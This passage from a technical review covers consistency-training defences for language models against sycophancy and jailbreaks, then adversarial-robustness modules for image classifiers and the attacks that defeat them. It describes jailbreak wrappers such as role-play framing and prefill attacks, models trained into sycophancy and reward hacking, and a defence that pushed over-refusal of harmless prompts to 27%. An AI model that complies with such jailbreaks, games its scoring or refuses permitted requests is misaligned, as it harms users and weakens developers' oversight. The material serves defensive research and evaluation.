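Irpan and colleagues tested both methods on four Gemma models and on Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its extended reasoning turned off. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. For sycophancy, they trained on questions from the ARC, OpenBookQA and BIG-Bench Hard datasets in which the user states a preference for a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Each cell below gives the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, then its accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions.

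| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 61.7 / 61.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 80.0 / 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 74.0 / 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 79.5 / 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 89.2 / 89.1 |

On the Gemma models, ACT and BCT are about equally good, each adding between 10 and 15 points of resistance. On Gemini, ACT added 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and reduced MMLU accuracy by 2.5 points. BCT added 3.2 points of resistance and reduced MMLU accuracy by 1.2. ACT also raised resistance much less than the patching results had suggested. On Gemma 2 2B, ACT added 15 points, about as much as patching one layer, while full patching added 37.

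Using the model's own answers as targets was important for BCT. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead, its MMLU accuracy fell to 66.4%.

For jailbreaks, they took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and wrapped them in several ways, such as adding a role-playing scenario or hiding the request in a long list of harmless ones. They kept only cases where the model refused the clean request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model. The next table gives the attack success rate on ClearHarm, a separate set of harmful requests, and the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts from WildJailbreak that the model answered.

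| Model | Before training | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4 / 95.2 | 16.9 / 93.3 | 2.1 / 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3 / 93.3 | 13.5 / 95.2 | 3.5 / 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8 / 98.1 | 72.4 / 100.0 | 33.7 / 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 / 97.1 | 56.3 / 100.0 | 11.0 / 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8 / 98.1 | 52.2 / 95.2 | 2.9 / 73.1 |

BCT stops far more jailbreaks than ACT on every model. ACT works fairly well on the two Gemma 2 models, but the three newer models still comply with more than half of the attacks. ACT did somewhat better with Gemini on WildguardTest, a set of jailbreak attempts labelled by people, where it lowered attack success from 47.2% to 24.0%, but BCT lowered it to 8.4%.

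BCT made Gemini safer, but the trained model refused 27% of the harmless prompts, up from 2%. Part of this increase comes from the rule for choosing the learning rate, which combined safety and helpfulness. Some other settings gave a smaller safety gain with fewer wrong refusals. With only 105 harmless prompts, small differences in the rate of wrong refusals mean little.

The two methods also change the model differently. As Irpan and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with BCT, sycophancy fell even though the distance between clean and wrapped activations rose, so close activations are not necessary for consistent answers. ACT barely reduced BCT's loss. Combining the methods on Gemini gave an average attack success rate of 6.6%, no better than the 5.7% for BCT alone, perhaps because BCT's gradients were much larger than those of ACT, which had a very small weight. Irpan and colleagues recommend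 BCT overall, partly because it is simpler to run.

### Constraining other parts of the network

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Both write their results to the residual stream, which is where ACT applies its loss. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, applied the same idea to the two parts themselves:

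| Method | What it matches | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | residual stream | squared distance |
| AttCT | how much each attention head draws on each earlier token | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| MLPCT | activations inside the MLP | cosine distance |
| BCT | the answer | cross-entropy |

They trained five models on 4,000 sycophancy prompts and measured how much more often each model chose an answer when the user suggested it. These are the differences on MMLU questions, in percentage points, so zero means that the suggestion had no effect:

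| Model | Before | BCT | ACT | AttCT | MLPCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52.0 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45.1 | 41.3 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.2 | 18.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8 | 24.2 | −0.2 | 8.6 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.8 | 24.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

All three internal methods nearly eliminated the effect, and accuracy without a suggestion changed by at most 1.6 points. BCT hardly helped, which is odd because Irpan and colleagues had found it as good as ACT on two of the same models. The training recipe is a likely reason for the difference. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained ACT, BCT and AttCT on the same data and got a third ranking, with BCT beating ACT on Gemma 2 2B but doing worst on Llama 3.1 8B. The papers disagree so much that none of these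 rankings deserves much confidence.

The near-zero figures also don't extend to all kinds of sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues tested their models on an Anthropic benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with users' stated views, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. Averaged over the five models, ACT lowered agreement only from 90% to 80%.

The paper's jailbreak table compares BCT, AttCT and MLPCT, but not ACT. AttCT roughly halved attack success on ClearHarm for the two Gemma models, from about 50% to 24%. It had little effect on Llama and Qwen3 8B. On Qwen3 4B, which had refused almost everything before training, it raised attack success from 6% to 27%.

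#### Attention to the wrapper

AttCT rests on the plausible idea that jailbreak wrappers work by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. Gautam and colleagues tested this on three models that had not had consistency training. They combined 200 harmful requests with four kinds of jailbreak wrapper and two harmless ones, and kept only the requests that each model refused without a wrapper. Jailbreak wrappers did divert attention to themselves, but to the same extent whether the model complied or refused, so the diversion didn't predict whether a jailbreak would succeed.

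In a second test, they held the request and the wrapper fixed and sampled 100 answers from each of three models. A linear classifier could predict from the residual stream and MLP activations whether Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B would comply, but it predicted much less well for Mistral 7B. In a third test, switching off selected attention heads completely reduced compliance with new jailbreak prompts and left behaviour on harmless prompts nearly unchanged, while weakening the heads had small and inconsistent effects. So some heads matter for jailbreaks, but the amount of attention the wrapper receives is a poor measure of jailbreak risk.

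For sycophancy, the three internal methods seem to teach the model much the same correction. They shift the activations of Gemma 3 4B in similar directions, with cosine similarities averaging about 0.75, whereas BCT shifts them in a nearly unrelated direction at the same layer. When Gautam and colleagues copied one layer-26 activation from the ACT-trained model into the original, it corrected 78% of the answers in which the original had followed the user's wrong suggestion and the trained models had not.

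#### Where there is no clean activation to match

Some attacks give the internal methods nothing to train on. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. Those words come after the whole prompt, so they don't change the activations on the prompt, and the ACT loss there starts at zero. Gautam and colleagues found that the attack raised compliance on Llama 3.1 8B by 52 points without a defence, 50 with ACT and zero with BCT. On Gemma 3 27B, ACT made the increase larger, from 36 to 80 points.

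ACT also failed when the problem built up over a conversation. Gemma 3 27B produces increasingly distressed replies when a user keeps rejecting its answers. After 20 rejections in open-ended chats, 62% of the original model's replies showed high distress, compared with 90% after ACT and none after BCT. Most of the conversation has no equivalent in the clean prompt, so the training target carries little information about how the model should respond. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend internal matching for wrappers around an unchanged prompt, and BCT for failures that develop in the response.

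### Fixed wrappers instead of a worst-case search

ACT and BCT train on wrappers that people or programs wrote in advance, whereas adversarial training on images searches for the worst change at each step. Text also has no obvious equivalent of a per-pixel limit of 8/255. The formula for ACT resembles FARE's without the inner maximum, so a low loss shows only that the model handles the wrappers in the training data.

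The jailbreak tests by Irpan and colleagues mixed wrappers from training with new ones, but the published rates don't separate the two. The tests also didn't include an attacker who keeps trying new wrappers against the trained model. Such an attacker could do better than a fixed list, so Gemini's 2.9% under BCT is a lower limit on the success of a determined attack. A 2026 paper by Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, cited by Gupta and colleagues, addresses adaptive attacks on reasoning models trained with ACT.

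ACT can fail even when a familiar hint is only moved to another place in the prompt. Gupta and colleagues put every training hint before the question, so that ACT's loss would cover the whole question, and then tested hints in other places. For a fair comparison, they used hints that the original Llama model followed about equally often before and after the answer options. ACT removed 82% of the model's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the options, but only 17% for those placed after them. For hints at the very end of the prompt, it removed less than a tenth of this tendency on both of their models. Varying the hints' position during BCT improved resistance to hints at the end, but on Llama it halved the benefit for hints at the start.

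Earlier work had identified a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer. After ACT, resetting those heads to their values on the clean prompt corrected between 60% and 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did before training. ACT had mostly changed the layers before these heads, so the route by which a hint changes the answer remained.

Language also differs from the image case because a user's hint may be right. A classifier loses nothing by ignoring an attacker's pixel changes, which contain no evidence about what a photograph shows. Gupta and colleagues added either a correct or a wrong hint to questions that the models got wrong without one. After training with ACT, BCT, AttCT or the reinforcement-learning method from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), correct hints had lost about as much influence as wrong ones. All of these methods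 can reach their lowest loss by ignoring the hint, which looks like pure improvement in tests that use only wrong hints.

ACT also lacks the label loss that most of the image defences use, so its target is only as good as the model's behaviour on the clean prompt. Irpan and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only jailbreak examples in which the model had refused the clean request. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) instead started with models fine-tuned to be sycophantic. ACT made them more sycophantic in 18 of 20 runs, raising the rate by 19 points on average, and BCT raised it by 10 points. But in models that had learned reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how their work is scored, ACT cut the behaviour by 55 points and BCT by 49.

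## Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS): learned channel importance and the attack on its extra classifier

Channel-wise Activation Suppressing (CAS), which Bai and colleagues proposed in 2021, adds a module that stays in the network at test time, whereas the alignment losses covered so far only change the network's weights. The module learns how much each channel matters to each class and scales the channels before the next layer uses them. Bai and colleagues reported higher accuracy both with and without an attack. In the same year, Yan and colleagues attacked the module itself and found CAS slightly less robust than plain adversarial training.

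### Two patterns in channel activations

Bai and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. They pooled the channels of the second-to-last layer and averaged their activations separately over clean test images and over versions of the same images attacked with PGD-20. In the ordinarily trained networks, attacked images produced higher activations than clean ones. Adversarial training narrowed the gap, mainly by lowering the activations of attacked images.

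They also measured how often images of a single class activated each of the 512 channels, counting a channel as active if it exceeded 1% of the largest activation among them. They then ranked the channels by how often clean images activated them. After ordinary training, attacked images activated the common channels less often and the rare ones more often, which is the more even pattern described earlier. Adversarial training brought the counts for clean and attacked images closer together, but attacked images still activated many of the channels ranked between about 350 and 500. Thresholds of 0.5% and 5% gave similar patterns. In an adversarially trained ResNet-152, 5,900 ImageNet photographs of dogs also activated channels more often when attacked.

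Bai and colleagues concluded from this that adversarial training corrects the excessive strength of the activations but not their uniformity across channels. They called the rarely used channels redundant and set out to suppress them.

The counts are weak evidence that these channels do harm. At a threshold of 1%, a barely active channel counts as much as the strongest one, and a channel that clean images rarely activate may still support the correct class when it is active. Yan and colleagues ranked channels by their final-layer weights, which measures harm more directly. They also objected that Bai and colleagues never showed that the channels CAS suppresses are the ones that attacks over-activate.

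### Earlier defences that pruned activations by size

Two earlier methods suppressed activations regardless of which class they support. In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) introduced the k-WTA rule, which replaces the ReLU and keeps only a layer's k largest activations. They designed it to destroy the gradient that attackers rely on.

In the four-channel example, suppose k is 2 and the activations are (2, 1, 0.5, 0.99). The rule keeps channels 1 and 2, so the margin is 2.5. If channel 4 rises to 1.01, it displaces channel 2, and the margin drops to 0.99. The gradient doesn't reflect this drop beforehand, because channel 4 contributes nothing to the output until the swap happens. With such swaps in every layer, the loss changes abruptly and gradient steps rarely make useful progress.

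Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, overcame the jumps by averaging gradients at 20,000 random points around each image. The accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone. Bai and colleagues ran a similar averaged attack on their own k-WTA network, and its accuracy fell from 50.72% under PGD-20 to 16.72%.

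Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) randomly chooses which activations to suppress. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, sampled activations from each layer with probabilities proportional to their size, set the unsampled ones to zero, and scaled up the rest to compensate. With four draws from the clean activations (3, 1, 0.5, 0), channel 3 survives 38% of the time, and SAP then raises it from 0.5 to 1.33, so its average stays at 0.5. SAP therefore adds noise without removing any channel on average, which suggests that an attacker could use the gradients of the unpruned network instead.

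The first published attack on SAP, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reported 0% accuracy, but it was tested on a faulty copy of the defence. SAP requires averaging predictions over many random passes, and the copy didn't do this. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, corrected the copy and found that the original attack failed on most images. They then built a new attack using gradients from the network without pruning, and it cut the accuracy of the network with pruning to 0.1%.

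### The CAS module

CAS chooses channels by class instead of by size. The module first pools each channel to its mean, giving the activations a. An auxiliary classifier, which is a single linear layer with weights M, then predicts the image's class from these numbers. The weight M with subscripts k and c says how much channel k contributes to class c, and the module uses it as the channel's importance. It multiplies every position in the channel by this weight:

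$$\tilde f_k = M_{k,c}\, f_k,\qquad c=\begin{cases} y & \text{in training}\\ \arg\max_j \sum_k M_{k,j}\,a_k & \text{at test time}\end{cases}$$

In training, the class c is the true label y. At test time the label is unknown, so the module uses the class its auxiliary classifier predicts. The weights it applies are called a mask here, although the formula does not limit them to the range from 0 to 1. A weight above 1 amplifies a channel, and a negative weight reverses its sign.

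The auxiliary classifiers and the rest of the network learn together from a joint loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'),y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p_s(x'),y\big)$$

Here p is the network's final output, p̂ with subscript s is the output of the auxiliary classifier in module s, S is the number of modules, and β sets the weight of the auxiliary classifiers' losses. PGD generates the training image x′ by maximising the same joint loss. Bai and colleagues combined CAS with TRADES and MART by applying those methods' losses to the auxiliary classifiers as well as to the final output.

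If the module comes after the network's last block, only pooling and the final linear layer W follow it. The final logit for class j is then

$$z_j = \sum_k W_{k,j}\, M_{k,c}\, a_k$$

so it depends on both the image and the module's choice of class, c. In training that choice is always correct. The final layer can therefore lower its loss by learning to recognise which mask the module has applied, and it gets no practice at correcting a wrong one.

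Bai and colleagues observed that a module placed near the output learns to make predictions very similar to the final layer's. They took this as reassurance that the module wouldn't introduce errors. The agreement also means the final layer offers little protection when an attacker fools the module.

### The reported gains

These are Bai and colleagues' results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All columns refer to the last checkpoint except the rightmost column, which gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint.

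| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack, last | AutoAttack, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% | 41.90% | 46.58% |
| With CAS | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% | 44.74% | 47.40% |
| TRADES | 83.50% | 52.80% | 50.90% | 47.46% | 48.28% |
| With CAS | 85.83% | 55.99% | 67.17% | 48.38% | 48.40% |
| MART | 82.16% | 52.67% | 49.44% | 45.45% | 47.06% |
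| With CAS | 86.95% | 54.37% | 63.16% | 46.39% | 48.45% |

CAS improved every figure and raised clean accuracy by 2.3 to 4.8 points, which few robustness methods do. Under AutoAttack, its advantage over standard adversarial training was 2.8 points at the last checkpoint but only 0.8 at the best, so most of the gain at the last checkpoint came from losing less to robust overfitting. For TRADES, the gain at the best checkpoint was 0.1 points.

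The C&W column calls for caution because C&W became a much weaker attack once CAS was added. The TRADES network's accuracy was 3.4 points higher under C&W than under AutoAttack without CAS, and 18.8 points higher with it.

CAS had an even larger effect on NAttack, a black-box attack that queries the network for its outputs. NAttack reduced accuracy to 45.05% on the adversarially trained network but only to 83.32% on the same network with CAS. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the network with CAS to 44.74%. Bai and colleagues attributed the C&W and NAttack results to the wider margins that suppression creates, because both attacks work on the logit margin. That explains why the two attacks failed, but AutoAttack's result shows that adversarial examples still existed.

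#### Placement and the effect of suppression

A ResNet-18 has four blocks of layers, and Bai and colleagues tried the module after different ones. They also trained a version in which the auxiliary classifier contributed to the loss but the module didn't scale any channels.

| Version, with adversarial training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.27% | 46.50% | 48.97% |
| After block 4, without suppression | 83.42% | 44.20% | 46.27% |
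| After block 2 | 71.89% | 40.26% | 46.46% |
| After block 3 | 83.05% | 47.84% | 48.19% |
| After block 4 | 86.79% | 48.88% | 53.33% |
| After blocks 3 and 4 | 83.77% | 48.27% | 54.62% |

The module worked best when placed after the last block, while placing it after the second lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. Early channels respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so a linear classifier that uses them often predicts the wrong class. At test time, each wrong prediction selects the wrong mask, even for clean images.

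The extra loss term lowered accuracy under PGD-20 by 2.3 points when used without suppression, while CAS with suppression raised it by 2.4. Bai and colleagues concluded that the robustness comes from suppression. But the comparison is fair only if the attack works equally well on both versions. An attacker doesn't have to deal with a choice of mask in the version without suppression, so its lower accuracy may be partly because it was easier to attack.

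### The re-test with a varied attack weight

Bai and colleagues attacked CAS through the joint loss, with β set to the value used in training. Yan and colleagues let the attacker choose β, including zero, which targets only the final output, and infinity, which targets only the auxiliary classifiers. The CAS network they tested was a ResNet-18 with two modules, so they also attacked each module separately. Its clean accuracy was 86.73%, compared with 84.56% for the plain adversarially trained network.

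| Target of the attack | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | PGD-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, final output only (β = 0) | 83.17% | 88.45% | 88.52% | 88.24% |
| CAS, β = 0.1 | 58.61% | 61.36% | 85.51% | 62.40% |
| CAS, β = 1 | 56.36% | 52.86% | 62.34% | 56.02% |
| CAS, β = 2 | 56.06% | 49.76% | 54.94% | 50.62% |
| CAS, β = 10 | 56.03% | 47.47% | 49.35% | 47.70% |
| CAS, both modules only | 56.02% | 47.06% | 48.31% | 46.55% |
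| CAS, first module only | 55.99% | 45.29% | 44.18% | 43.22% |
| CAS, second module only | 82.68% | 87.87% | 87.79% | 87.72% |
| No module | 55.11% | 46.62% | 45.95% | 44.72% |

Whether CAS beats plain adversarial training depends on which part of the network the attack targets. At β = 2, CAS leads by 5.9 points under PGD-100. The lead shrinks to 1.8 points when the attack targets both modules, and CAS falls 1.5 points behind when the attack targets only the first module.

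When PGD-100 attacked the final output, the network classified 88.24% of images correctly, more than it did without an attack. Accuracy was also lower under the single step of FGSM than under 20 or 100 steps of PGD, which is a common sign of gradient masking. The same sign appears at β = 1 and β = 2, where accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after 20. These results alone were reason to distrust the measured accuracy under attack.

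CAS also scored lower than plain adversarial training in the other PGD-100 tests that Yan and colleagues ran. At the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10, it scored 45.69%, compared with 49.47% for plain adversarial training. At the last checkpoint, CAS scored 43.75% to plain adversarial training's 45.81% on SVHN, a set of house-number images, and 59.51% to its 60.99% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

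Yan and colleagues had an interest in this result because they were proposing a rival module. But they scored CAS leniently in one respect, by reporting the lowest accuracy under any single attack setting. Counting an image as broken if any of the settings broke it, as AutoAttack does, would have given the same or a lower accuracy.

### Why attacking the final output fails

The cause is the step that selects the mask using the auxiliary classifier's top class. A small change to the image usually doesn't change the top class, so this step has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. An attacker can use the gradient of the final output to find damaging changes under the current mask, but not to find changes that would switch the mask.

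In the four-channel example, suppose for simplicity that the auxiliary classifier uses the same weights as the final layer and that each mask multiplies channels by one or zero. As shown earlier, the true class's mask keeps channels 1 and 2 and raises the attacked image's margin from −0.5 to 2.5. The rival's mask keeps channels 3 and 4 and lowers the margin to −3.0. Training uses the label to choose the mask, so the true class's mask is applied. At test time, the auxiliary classifier chooses the mask from the unmasked activations, and because their margin is −0.5, it chooses the rival's.

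An attack on the final output would have trouble getting that far. It starts from the clean image, where the true class's mask is in place and the final margin is

$$a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$$

Channels 3 and 4 don't appear in this expression, so an attacker following the gradient has no reason to raise them. Lowering channels 1 and 2 reduces the margin, but ReLU activations can't be negative, so the margin can't fall below zero while this mask applies.

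The auxiliary classifier's margin includes all four channels:

$$a_1 + 0.5\,a_2 - a_3 - a_4$$

An attacker who targets this quantity has a useful gradient from the start. Suppose the attack moves the activations in a straight line from the clean values, (3, 1, 0.5, 0), to the adversarial ones, (2, 1, 1.5, 1.5). The auxiliary margin falls steadily from 3.0 and reaches zero six-sevenths of the way there. By then the final margin has fallen only from 3.5 to 2.64. The mask then switches, and the final margin drops abruptly to −2.64.

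The same reasoning explains the row for the second module in the re-test. That module receives features that the first module has already scaled, so an attack on it also does not account for the first module's choice of mask. It failed just as badly as the attack on the final output. The reasoning also suggests why mixing the losses weakened the attack: the terms for the final output and the second module use part of the perturbation budget on changes that matter only under the current mask.

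Yan and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the final prediction follows the mask. Their module, CIFS, scales channels by their gradients. In one version, only the top predicted class determined the mask, as in CAS. When they attacked that module's prediction with PGD-20, the module and the full network both had 47.24% accuracy. They concluded that once an attack makes the module's prediction wrong, the final prediction is wrong too.

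Negative mask weights could explain how an attack pushes accuracy above the clean level, which the example doesn't cover. Suppose the auxiliary classifier wrongly picks the rival for a clean image, and the rival's mask multiplies channel 1 by −0.5. Raising channel 1 then hurts the true class in the final output, so an attacker raises it. That also increases the auxiliary classifier's score for the true class and may restore the correct mask. Neither team tested this explanation.

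### The original robustness checks

Bai and colleagues considered whether an attacker could exploit the module. Besides attacking the joint loss, they ran PGD-20 on the auxiliary classifier alone and measured 47.99% accuracy, compared with 46.50% for the final output of a network without CAS. They also ran Margin Decomposition, which splits the logit margin into its two terms and attacks them in stages. It is designed for networks in which one term's gradient dominates the other's.

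| Training | Without CAS | With CAS, attack on the module | With CAS, attack on the joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.35% | 46.27% | 49.56% |
| TRADES | 48.47% | 53.51% | 55.53% |
| MART | 46.99% | 49.89% | 55.75% |

In every row, attacking the module alone lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 5.9 points more than attacking the joint loss did. The original paper therefore already contained evidence that its main white-box results, which came from the joint loss, overstated robustness. CAS was still 2.9 to 5.0 points ahead under the module attack, which conflicts with the re-test. One difference is that Bai and colleagues usually inserted one module, after block 4, while the re-tested network had two. Perhaps a single module keeps a small advantage and adding an earlier one creates an easier target.

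Other checks in the paper were less informative. CAS scored 53.20% under the averaged attack that had defeated k-WTA, and 56.47% under an attack that averages gradients over a defence's randomness, which had reduced SAP's accuracy from 46.35% to 19.98%. Bai and colleagues correctly took this as a sign that CAS doesn't depend on randomness. But these attacks target noise and jagged losses, and the weak point of CAS is a deterministic choice of class. Ordinary PGD-20 lowered accuracy further, to 48.88%, so neither attack was a stronger test of CAS.

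They also showed that accuracy under PGD-20 fell steadily as the perturbation budget grew, reaching 2.48% at 32/255, and argued that this ruled out misleading gradients. This check rules out only severe cases, as does the similar check on logit squeezing.

Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in many of the 13 defences they broke. Nearly all the original papers included adaptive attacks, but these were often more complicated and weaker than they could have been. A recurring lesson was to attack only the one or two components that a defence depends on. Adding loss terms tends to make the attack harder to optimise, as the joint loss did for CAS.

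Neither paper tries some of the obvious attacks on CAS. An attacker could take each wrong class in turn and raise the auxiliary classifier's score for it until the mask switches. An attacker could also keep the hard choice of mask when running the network but replace it, when computing gradients, with an average of all the masks weighted by the auxiliary classifier's probabilities. The gradient would then include information about the other masks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this kind of substitution in 2018, three years before CAS.

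AutoAttack results for CAS are inconclusive. Bai and colleagues don't say whether their test targeted the final output or the module, and other teams got the opposite result. Yan and colleagues ran two of AutoAttack's components, Auto-PGD and Square Attack, on 2,000 images and measured 42.70% accuracy with CAS and 44.00% without. That difference is only 26 images, but in 2026 Gonçalves and colleagues also found CAS slightly below plain adversarial training under AutoAttack, even though it was ahead under PGD-20.

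## Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS): scaling channels by their gradients

CAS was fragile because an attacker who fooled its extra classifier also made it apply the wrong mask. Yan and colleagues showed this and, in the same paper, proposed Channel-wise Importance-based Feature Selection (CIFS). CIFS also scales channels at test time, but it computes each channel's importance from a gradient and considers the two most likely classes instead of one. At the last training checkpoint, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-100 from 44.72% to 48.70%. At the best checkpoint, the gain was only 0.3 points.

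### Positively and negatively relevant channels

Yan and colleagues define a channel's relevance to a class as the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the channel's activation. A channel is positively relevant if the gradient is above zero and negatively relevant otherwise. For channels just before the final linear layer, the gradient is the channel's weight for the class.

Adversarial training left many negatively relevant channels too active on attacked images. Yan and colleagues also noticed that the training protected some classes much better than others. Under PGD-20, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classified 69.0% of automobiles correctly but only 16.7% of cats. The most active channels for automobiles tended to be those with the largest weights for that class, while those for cats ranked between about 26th and 125th by weight.

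They therefore hypothesised that a network becomes more robust if it suppresses negatively relevant channels and scales the others in line with their relevance. The comparison of classes is weak evidence for the scaling. It covers only a few classes, and cats may be hard to defend simply because they look like dogs. Yan's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms*, which includes this work, describes the idea as scaling channels by their relevance to the true category. That category isn't available at test time, so CIFS has to predict it.

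### From a rough prediction to a mask

CIFS attaches a small classifier, called a probe, to the layer it modifies. The probe produces a logit q for each class, and the module collects the highest-scoring classes in a set C. It then measures how much the sum of their logits would rise if every value in channel k rose by the same small amount u:

$$g_k=\frac{\partial}{\partial u_k}\sum_{c\in C} q_c(f+u)\,\Big|_{u=0}$$

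Finally, a function turns each relevance g into a non-negative multiplier m for the whole channel. Yan and colleagues tried three:

$$\text{sigmoid: } m_k=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_k}}\qquad \text{softplus: } m_k=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\big(1+e^{\alpha g_k}\big)\qquad \text{softmax: } m_k=\frac{e^{g_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}$$

With their settings (α = 10 for the sigmoid, α = 5 for the softplus and T = 1 for the softmax), a layer with four channels would get these multipliers:

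| Relevance | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Softplus | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Softmax | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

The sigmoid works almost like a switch, so using it tests suppression alone. The softplus and softmax also rank the helpful channels. The softmax multipliers always add up to 1, so one channel's multiplier can increase only if others decrease.

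The probe makes training manageable because it has its own short path from the features to a prediction, so its gradient doesn't involve the later layers or any other module. Without it, the module would have to run the rest of the network, take the gradient of the output, scale the channels and run the same layers again. Training would then have to differentiate through that gradient, which requires second derivatives. With modules in two layers, the earlier module's gradient would pass through the later module, and training would need third derivatives. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training less stable.

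If the probe is a single linear layer, the gradient is just a sum of its weights:

$$g_k=\sum_{c\in C} M_{k,c}$$

When C contains only one class, this is the same importance score that CAS uses, but CIFS never reverses a channel's sign. A linear probe allows very few masks: ten classes form 45 pairs, so a module that uses the top two classes has only 45 possible masks.

In the main experiments, Yan and colleagues placed CIFS modules after the last two blocks of the network. The last module used a linear probe and the earlier one a small two-layer network, because earlier features are harder to separate linearly. Using linear probes in both modules lowered clean accuracy from 83.86% to 81.52% and left accuracy under PGD-100 about the same. The probes and the rest of the network are trained together with the same kind of joint loss as in CAS. During training, the true label replaces the probe's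 top prediction in C.

### What the three masks did

All three masks improved the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, from 46.64% without a mask to 49.87% with the sigmoid, 50.38% with the softplus and 51.23% with the softmax. Suppression therefore accounts for 3.2 points of the gain, and ranking the helpful channels adds up to 1.4 more. The paper doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so the order of the three masks is less certain than their improvement over the unmasked model.

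CIFS changed the activations as intended, which Bai and colleagues had not shown for CAS. In the plain network, attacked images of aeroplanes still clearly activated the channels ranked from about 300th to 512th by weight. With the sigmoid, most channels beyond the 100th had average activations below 5% of the largest. The softplus and softmax networks relied on only a handful of channels, and most of the others had weights near zero and little activity.

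The weakest classes also improved, but only slightly narrowed the imbalance between classes. With the softmax, accuracy on attacked images rose from 16.7% to 22.3% for cats and from 25.5% to 28.8% for deer. Yan and colleagues acknowledged that they had only an intuitive explanation for why adjusting the channels makes a network more robust.

### Why two classes work better than one

An attack usually pushes the true class out of first place but not far down the network's ranking. Under PGD-20, the plain network ranked the true class first for 46.62% of images, in the top two for 71.71%, and in the top three for 81.60%. A mask based on the top two classes therefore uses the true class much more often than a mask based on the top class alone.

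The four-channel example shows how this helps. Suppose the true class has weights (1, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) and the rival has (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which gives the same differences as before. The probe and the final layer both use these weights, and the mask is the sigmoid. For the attacked activations, (2, 1, 1.5, 1.5), the margin depends on which classes determine the mask:

| Classes behind the mask | Relevances | Margin |
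|---|---|---|
| No mask | none | −0.50 |
| True class | (1, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2.48 |
| Rival | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | −1.73 |
| Both | (1, 0.5, 0, 0) | 1.00 |

When a rival class ranks above the true class, a top-one module would use the rival's mask, whereas a top-two module uses both classes and corrects the error. The top-two mask stays the same if the two classes swap places, so an attacker gains nothing from a swap alone.

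However, the correction depends on the weights. If the true class had weights (1, 0.5, 0, 0) and the rival (0, 0, 1, 1), the differences would again be the same, but the top-two mask would leave all four channels almost unchanged and the margin would stay at −0.5. The module can't suppress a channel that strongly supports the rival, because the rival is one of the two classes used to compute the mask. Yan and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, because attacked images are usually assigned to a similar class, such as dog instead of cat, and similar classes share many useful features. They leave it to later layers to separate the two classes.

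They tested the choice under PGD-20, attacking either a probe alone or the joint loss:

| Classes used | Clean | Probe, attack on the probe | Final output, attack on the probe | Final output, attack on the joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No module | 84.56% | – | – | 46.62% |
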